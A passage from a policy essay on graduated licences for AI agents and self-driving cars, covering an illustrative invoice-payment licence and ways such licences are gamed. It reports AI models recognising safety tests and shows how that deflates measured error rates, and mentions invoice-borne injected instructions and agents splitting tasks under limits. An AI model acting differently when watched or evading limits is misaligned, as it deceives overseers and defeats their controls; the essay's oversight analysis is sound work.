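Suppose a company receives 500 invoices a week and wants an agent to pay them. Hsu and colleagues classify moving funds as irreversible, so payment should have tighter limits than reading or drafting. The following licence is illustrative.

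| Step | What the agent may do alone | What a clerk approves | Evidence needed to enter the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoices, match them to orders and deliveries, and draft payments | Every payment | Tests on past invoices |
| 2 | Pay known suppliers up to $1,000 per invoice and $25,000 a day | All other payments | 3,000 correct drafts for invoices of this size |
| 3 | Pay known suppliers up to $10,000 per invoice and $100,000 a day | All other payments | 30,000 correct drafts for invoices between $1,000 and $10,000 |

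The agent is barred at every step from adding a supplier, changing bank details, raising its own limits or giving its credentials to another agent. The payment system refuses these actions, so the restrictions hold even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. When a supplier appears to have changed its bank details, a clerk phones the supplier on the number already on file.

A serious error is a payment to the wrong party, for the wrong amount or for a debt that the company does not owe. By the rule of three, 30,000 tasks without one put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at

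3 ÷ 30,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If the agent makes one serious error along the way, the company needs about 47,000 tasks to reach the same bound.

The payment limits explain why step 2 can require less evidence. Suppose all 26,000 invoices a year fell within the limits of one step. After 3,000 clean drafts, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 1,000, or 26 errors a year, each costing at most $1,000. After 30,000 clean drafts, it is 2.6 errors a year, each costing at most $10,000. The upper bound on the expected loss is $26,000 a year in both cases, so ten times as many clean drafts support a payment limit ten times as high.

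This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a fraudster who finds wording that fools the agent can send a hundred false invoices in a morning. Only the daily limit would then contain the loss.

Three events should trigger demotion:

1. **A serious error.** Invoices of the affected kind return to step 1 until the company has found the cause and tested a repair. A second error of the same kind sends all invoices back.
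2. **Inattentive clerks.** The company occasionally inserts a false payment into the approval queue and intercepts it if a clerk lets it through. If clerks miss more than one in ten, their approvals no longer count as evidence, and the agent cannot move up.
3. **A change to the model, tools or credentials.** The agent returns to step 1 until it passes new tests.

The first response to an error has to be narrow because good agents also make mistakes. An agent that makes one serious error per 20,000 invoices has half the error rate the standard allows, but over 26,000 invoices it still has a 1 − *e*^−1.3, or about 73%, chance of making at least one. If every error stopped all automatic payments, the company would soon be tempted to overlook some of them.

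The second trigger helps keep the evidence reliable. If reviewers noticed only 13.6% of errors, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers noticed, 30,000 apparently clean tasks would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 7 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

### How much evidence survives a model update

A single company could not reach step 3 on live evidence alone. At 500 invoices a week, it would take 60 weeks to process 30,000. If only a fifth of the invoices were between $1,000 and $10,000, the company would need almost six years to qualify for step 3. Models are updated much more often than that. If the company changed models every 13 weeks, it would process 6,500 invoices with each one, and even a perfect record on those would leave the bound at 4.6 in 10,000.

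When the model changes, tests of the payment limits, the supplier list and the rule on bank details still apply, because those controls don't depend on the model. Tests of how well the agent reads invoices don't automatically remain valid. Hsu and colleagues would normally void a profile after a model change that could alter the tested behaviour. Zhang and Zhang would let the user approve certain kinds of change in advance, much as the FDA can for medical software.

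Invoices are easier to test on than road journeys, because a company can run a new model on old invoices without moving any money. Suppose it has 30,000 past invoices whose correct payments it has already verified. If the new model's decisions match those payments on 29,900 invoices, staff need to examine only the other 100. If none of those is a serious error, the company has re-established the 1-in-10,000 bound in days, at least for invoices like the old ones.

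However, the archive can't contain future frauds, and a new model might respond differently to instructions that a criminal has hidden in an invoice. The company should therefore add new attacks to the test and keep the agent at the lower limit for some weeks after each update.

### Why a general licence fits poorly

The invoice licence works because the job has a short list of actions and answers that someone can check. A general-purpose agent may be asked to do anything from planning a holiday to reorganising a company's files, so nobody can count 30,000 independent trials of a single, defined task. Hsu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about platforms on which bank staff build their own agents. They argue that a single profile for such a platform "would be too broad to bind anything". They would instead certify a ceiling on what any agent built there can do, and give each agent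 its own profile within that ceiling.

Ranking agents by autonomy level alone can also put their risks in the wrong order. Hsu and colleagues point out that a fully autonomous read-only agent is, judged by its actions, less dangerous than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The read-only agent would nevertheless rank higher on Feng and colleagues' scale.

Groups of agents are also difficult to license, because together they can do things that none of them could do alone. One agent might retrieve account details, a second prepare a payment and a third submit it, even if nobody divided the work to evade a limit. Feng and colleagues also allow an agent's "user" to be another AI, so an L2 agent could collaborate with other software all day without consulting a person. A licence would have to specify which approvals must come from a human and cover each task across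 every agent that handles it.

A bank can refuse a payment from any agent without valid credentials, including a copy of a downloadable model on someone's own computer, which a regulator cannot demote. The main advantage of control at the point of action is that it doesn't depend on who made the model or whether the model has changed. It fails where nobody has to approve the action, as when an agent writes malicious software on its owner's machine.

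Licences limited to one field avoid many of these problems. A regulator can license an agent to pay known suppliers up to $1,000, but "an L4 agent" is too vague to license. Hsu and colleagues list 52 uses in finance and 12 classes of action, and they expect specialists in other fields to write their own lists. Utah's trial of prescription renewals also uses a list, in this case of drugs.

### Rules on capability, liability or a ban

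A good practical argument for regulating models or their developers instead is that a few companies build the most capable models, while millions of people run agents. Any of those people may be able to raise an agent's autonomy by changing a setting. Developers also choose the defaults. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and that single decision raised the usual autonomy of a widely used agent. A rule requiring developers to test such changes first would reach far more people than individual licences could.

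Capability rules are also better suited to addressing deliberate misuse, which approval steps do not prevent. But they treat all uses of a model alike. Interface argues that capability creates the potential for harm, while the actual risk depends on where people use the agent and how much control they keep.

Liability covers the open-ended tasks that no licence could list, and it needs no prior approval. But it usually applies after the harm is done, and the victim must show what caused it. The Regulatory Review notes that tort law traditionally looks for a clear link between human intent and harm, which an autonomous agent can obscure. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might work poorly when agents act very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret.

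A court may soon clarify what developers owe the public. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, according to Blycha and colleagues. The state alleges the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. For agents with modest powers, liability and insurance may be enough. The argument for requiring permission first is stronger where a single action could cause more damage than the operator could pay for.

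Mitchell and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because the risks to people grow as users give up control. A ban is clearer than granting permissions in steps, and it doesn't depend on a regulator resisting commercial pressure to grant the last one. It also makes sense given how little anyone has tested widening an agent's authority.

It is hard to decide which agents a ban should cover. A bank's fraud software has to block a card payment within milliseconds, so a person cannot approve each decision. Hsu and colleagues argue that such a system, with strict limits and a tested way to fail safely, may be safer than one that relies on an inattentive supervisor. Feng and colleagues would also consider allowing L5 agents in closed environments where their actions cannot affect the outside world. A narrower ban would cover only agents that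 can take irreversible actions in open environments, with no enforced limits and no way for a person to intervene. A licensing system could adopt that ban by not licensing such agents at any level.

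## How graduated licences are gamed

Under a graduated licence, a company gains by appearing to need less control than it does. The crudest way to do this is to withhold information, as Cruise did about the car that dragged a pedestrian and as two Boeing pilots did about MCAS. Most other tactics don't require lying. Some are legal, and in several cases the company had a reasonable argument for what it did.

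### Claiming a lower level

California requires an autonomous vehicle permit only for systems at SAE Level 3 or above. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for the driving. Tesla classes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system it sells to car owners, as Level 2, so neither Tesla nor its customers need a permit to use it.

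In July 2025 Tesla started a ride service in the Bay Area with a human driver in every car. Tesla (2025) told the CPUC that it had completed more than 40,000 rides by the end of October, and that almost all of them used its driving system at some point. Its only CPUC permit is a charter permit. *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch* (Fuentes, Pena and Behle, 2025) reproduces a CPUC statement that Tesla could carry the public in a non-autonomous vehicle but not in an autonomous one, even with a driver. Tesla has also held a DMV permit to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver since 2014, but it cannot charge for rides under that permit.

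An official at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) later compared Tesla's charter permit to a limousine company's, according to Gizmodo's *California Regulator Says Tesla's 'Robotaxis' Are More Like a Limo*. Waymo and Zoox must report their miles, their passenger numbers and any car stuck for more than two minutes, but Tesla, which calls its service "Robotaxi", does not have to.

Tesla's legal argument is strong. As Tesla (2026) pointed out in a later filing, state law excludes systems that cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Other charter and ride-hailing drivers use Level 2 systems from Toyota, Ford and other makers without special permission. The human driver also has practical value. When a power cut in December 2025 left Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco traffic, Tesla's cars completed all their rides.

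Tesla's safety evidence is weaker. The company told the CPUC that drivers using its technology had one crash per 6.36 million miles, compared with one per 702,000 miles for American drivers generally. The comparison does not adjust for road type or car age, and it measures the system and its supervisor together. The ride service has provided too few rides to show whether it crashes less often than human drivers. If the 40,000 rides averaged ten miles and injured nobody, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 7.5 injury crashes per million miles, about ten times the human average that Kalra and Paddock used.

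The weakness in the rules is that an SAE level depends on the role the manufacturer assigns to the person, not on how well the car drives. A company could improve its software until drivers almost never intervened and still call it Level 2. In the same 2026 filing, Tesla described its service in Austin, Texas, as autonomous. Both descriptions can be correct because the two services use people differently, but California gets much less information about the service it hosts.

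From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge found the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the agency accepted the findings in December 2025 but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

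Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 (Electrek, 2026). Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided both suspensions (California DMV, 2026, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*). It also sued to have the order vacated, calling it "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* dates the complaint to 13 February, four days before the DMV announced that Tesla had complied.

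In the marketing case, Tesla suggested a higher level of automation to customers than it claimed to regulators. The Level 2 classification depends on the customer watching the road, and a customer who believes the advertisement may stop doing so. The case rested on the DMV's finding that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, so it does not show that Tesla chose the wrong level. Tesla says it needs no autonomous vehicle permit for the same reason.

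Waymo, which competes with Tesla, asked the CPUC to stop Level 2 services from calling themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla replied that existing law already covers misleading advertisements. But the DMV's rule on describing vehicles as autonomous, section 228.32 of the California DMV regulations, covers advertising "for the sale or lease of a vehicle", which doesn't include taxi rides. General consumer law does cover services, but enforcement can be slow. In the DMV's case, almost five years passed between the first advertisements and Tesla's correction.

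A better countermeasure would attach the reporting duty to the service instead of the level. Regulators could require any company that supplies the car, the driving software and the driver to report its miles, crashes and takeovers. The rule would need to be that narrow because a broader one would burden every ride-hailing driver whose car can keep itself in a lane. Driver assistance is common, and Tesla cites an insurance industry estimate that half or more of registered vehicles will have it by 2028.

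Claiming a lower level already has one disadvantage in California. Only autonomous miles driven under a testing permit count towards a deployment permit, so Tesla's supervised rides should not bring it closer to the 50,000 miles it would need.

The reporting gap was still open in late 2026. CPUC (2025) included driver assistance in the scope of its new rulemaking, but the CPUC draft of September 2026 does not cover it. Tesla could hardly use the tactic of calling a system driver assistance for its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab was carrying passengers in some American cities by November, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026).

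### Choosing a lenient jurisdiction

Uber had tried a similar argument in California in 2016. On 14 December it began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that the cars needed constant monitoring and were therefore not autonomous. The permit cost $150, and 20 companies already had one. The DMV rejected the argument and revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week later. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no comparable permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, had publicly welcomed the company.

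A state permit applies only within that state, so the California DMV stopped Uber's testing in San Francisco without making the testing any safer. Uber was able to meet the permit requirement, and it obtained a California permit in March 2017.

One countermeasure, a national minimum standard, would reduce the gain from moving, but Congress might set the minimum low and forbid states to exceed it. States could then lose the power that California used against Waymo, and they would learn less from each other's experiments.

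California's 2026 rules for heavy trucks offer a more modest remedy. Truck makers can complete most of their test miles outside California, but only if they give the California DMV all the reports the state requires for those miles. This makes it harder to test carelessly in another state and then present only a mileage total. But the DMV has few ways to check what happened in the other state.

A state that approves quickly can still be stricter than others in some respects. In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) authorised three companies to carry paying passengers in fully autonomous vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles in its first 12 months, while Waymo and Aviari may run 1,000 each. These caps do not match the companies' experience, since Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June. They may simply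 reflect what each company requested. But Nevada caps fleets, while California lets a company expand a deployed fleet without a new application.

A company can also gain by threatening to move. Tesla warned the CPUC that limits on driver assistance could send investment to other markets, and recommended the laws of 15 other states as models. The warning may be accurate, but a regulator cannot easily tell a real plan to leave from a bargaining position.

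### Supervision in name only

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars, with a driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving, and relied on the test driver to handle emergencies. It had also cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage.

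The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Herzberg might still have died if Uber had stayed in California, because California also allowed a single test driver.

Psychologists had long warned that people monitoring automation can miss its failures. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. They noticed only about a third of its failures if its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths if it varied. Similarly, the paid testers of Anthropic's coding agent approved most of its dangerous commands.

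A better system can therefore be more dangerous to supervise. The following numbers are illustrative.

| | Early software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| Share that the driver catches | 99% | 80% |
| Errors that nobody catches | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 50,000 miles |

The software has improved tenfold, but uncaught errors have doubled because the driver has less reason to pay attention. A licence that requires "a safety driver" without measuring the driver's attention would treat the system the same before and after this change.

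The obvious countermeasure is to monitor the supervisor. Tesla says its system warns an inattentive driver and, if the driver does not respond sufficiently, switches off for the rest of the trip. A regulator could require such systems in test cars and exclude miles driven with an inattentive supervisor from the company's record. But cameras intrude on workers who spend all day in front of them, and they can miss a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else. Putting a second person in the car helps, but it roughly doubles the labour cost.

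### Managing the metric

Until 2026 California required companies that tested autonomous cars to report "disengagements", when the technology failed or safe operation required the test driver to take over. Journalists and investors used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, but the figure depended heavily on each company's judgement about which takeovers to count.

Apple's report for 2018 shows how much the definition of a disengagement mattered. Overall, it reported one about every 1.1 miles. In July Apple began to count only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and reported one about every 2,000 miles. Apple disclosed the change, so it did not deceive the DMV. But its cars could not have become almost 2,000 times better in a few months, so most of the apparent improvement must have come from the new definition.

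The rankings also didn't account for chance. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement per 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo's one per 13,219. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles, with six disengagements, so its true rate could have been anywhere from one per about 8,300 miles to one per about 49,000 (a 95% interval). It could easily have been worse than Waymo's.

The ranking also rewards companies for testing on easy roads and for discouraging drivers from taking over. Cruise and Waymo both publicly criticised the measure. Their criticism was sound, though they had a commercial interest in their rankings.

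California's DMV replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures in its revised draft of December 2025 (*DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles*, 2025). The new category should exclude takeovers that reveal little, such as a driver taking the wheel to park, but it could also exclude some that reveal a lot. If a car misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver brakes, a company might argue that nothing in the system failed.

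Two features of the 2026 rules make manipulation harder. Deployed companies must file a report even when they had no collisions or failures, so they cannot hide an incident just by not filing. Police notices also give the DMV information the company does not control. But makers of privately owned cars can leave the date, time and location out of their failure reports, which protects owners' privacy and makes the reports harder to check against police records.

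Using several measures at once is the best protection against gaming, because a company that discourages takeovers to improve its takeover figure may worsen its collision rate. Collisions are harder to redefine than takeovers, but they are much rarer, so the DMV has to wait longer for a reliable rate before it can judge a company.

### Performing for the test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised an official emissions test. The cars' pollution controls worked fully during the test, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

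Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after federal and Californian regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The regulators' most effective tool was therefore withholding the next approval, which Volkswagen needed to keep selling new cars.

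The test was vulnerable because it was standardised. Every car followed the same speeds in the same conditions, which made results comparable but also made the test easy to recognise. The European Union added road tests in 2017. Traffic, hills and weather make those results less consistent, so the EU at first allowed new cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

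AI models can recognise tests too. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported similar behaviour in other models that year. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review that governments commissioned from independent experts, concluded in 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

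Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves worse outside it. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, a developer may never have intended the behaviour, so the threat of punishment would do less to prevent it. But a licence based on test results assumes that the model acts the same way in both settings. Suppose that a model makes a serious error in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and makes no errors in those. Its error rate in testing would be

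0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

An AI system that makes serious errors in 1% of real tasks but only 0.1% of tests would make three on average in 3,000 tests, instead of 30. It would also have about a 5% chance of making none, and the rule of three would then put the upper bound on its error rate at 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would not correct this, because the tests differ from the real tasks.

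The closest equivalent to a road test is to compare test results with records of real use and investigate any gap. For an agent that pays invoices, the company could have clerks check a random sample of ordinary payments after the agent has made them. This takes staff time and exposes customers' data to reviewers. It also finds some errors only after they have caused harm, which is a good reason to keep early permissions small.

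### Splitting tasks and renaming systems

Another possible tactic is to divide a task among several agents so that each stays below its limit, although there is little evidence that anyone has used it against an AI licence. Criminals already do something similar with cash. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people split a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report, which is itself a crime known as structuring.

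If the invoice licence described earlier applied to each agent separately, a company could exceed its daily limit by using several agents. At the second step, an agent may pay $25,000 a day without approval. A company with four such agents could pay $100,000 a day, the limit for the third step, with a tenth of the evidence that step requires. It might do so innocently, because it had grown and needed more agents.

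Applying the limit to the company's total would close this gap. American banks must similarly add together a customer's cash deposits on the same day. The payment system would have to identify which agents act for the same company. A single bank could do this easily, but it would be much harder across several banks because they would have to share information about their customers.

A company could also replace a restricted system with a "new" version that has the same fault. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are two product names for one AI model. The government's June order covered both, but an order that named only one would not have covered the other.

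California is fairly well protected against companies renaming software to escape a restriction, because the restriction applies to the manufacturer's permit. For AI agents, a regulator could apply the restriction to any successor by default until the company shows that the fault is gone. This would delay some real improvements, including repairs, so a test of that specific fault should be enough to lift the restriction.

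### Pressure on regulators

Regulators can weaken a graduated licence even when companies don't deceive them. A company that wants a wider permission applies for it, and its customers and investors may be waiting for the result. Usually nobody applies to narrow a permission, so even a neutral agency will spend more of its time considering expansions. Small expansions can add up, as small changes can across successive clearances of medical devices.

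The California Public Utilities Commission's approval of all-hours driverless service in August 2023 is a plausible example of how graduated licences are gamed. According to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, the commissioners had evidence that driverless cars blocked public transport by stopping in unsafe places, but set no benchmarks for improvement. If so, the next expansion would have no agreed standard to meet.

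The CPUC draft of September 2026 would also remove several occasions for review. Staff could grant some exemptions from the charter rules without a vote, and these would last as long as the company's authorisation and stay in force during a suspension. Each change is sensible on its own. Some of the exemptions cover equipment such as windscreen wipers, which a vehicle without a human driver may not need, and nobody had contested them. But the draft would also add duties, such as a plan for passenger safety at airports.

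Expiry dates would counter this pressure by making the company justify its existing permission as well as any expansion. California's deployment permits have no end date. But regular renewals would take staff time and make investment riskier, and an overworked agency might approve renewals automatically.

When partial sanctions are available, a regulator may choose a restriction because it is easier to impose than a suspension, even when a suspension is the right response. The 2023 cap on Cruise's fleet was quick to arrange but left the cars' faults in place. The order barring Waymo from freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*) was a better use of a restriction because it matched the hazard.

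Section 228.22 does not require the DMV to publish its reasons for choosing a restriction over a suspension. The DMV should have to state which hazard the restriction addresses, how the restriction reduces it, and what further event would lead to suspension. A company could use that statement to challenge the order in court. Writing it also takes time, so in an emergency the DMV should be able to act first and publish its reasons within a few days.

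### Which tactics a total ban would face

| Tactic | Would it work against a total ban? |
|---|---|
| Withholding information | Yes. A company could hide that it was using the system at all |
| Claiming a lower level | Yes, and the gain would be larger, because the definition would decide whether the company could operate |
| Moving elsewhere | Yes, unless other jurisdictions had the same ban |
| Supervision in name only | Yes, if the ban allowed supervised systems |
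| Managing the metric or performing for the test | No, unless the ban had exemptions that depended on results |
| Splitting tasks | Only if the ban applied above a certain size or capability |
| Renaming a system | Only if the ban listed particular products |
| Pressure on regulators | Yes, as demands for exemptions or repeal |

Uber's dispute with California shows two of these weaknesses, neither of which involves secrecy. Uber had no permit, so the DMV's position amounted to a complete ban on its tests. Uber first claimed that the ban did not cover its cars, then left the state.

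A ban's main advantage is that an inspector only has to establish that the system is operating. Anyone can see that a driverless taxi has no driver. But the difference between a supervised and an unsupervised AI agent may be one setting on a private computer, so a ban on unsupervised agents would need many of the same logs and checks as a licence.
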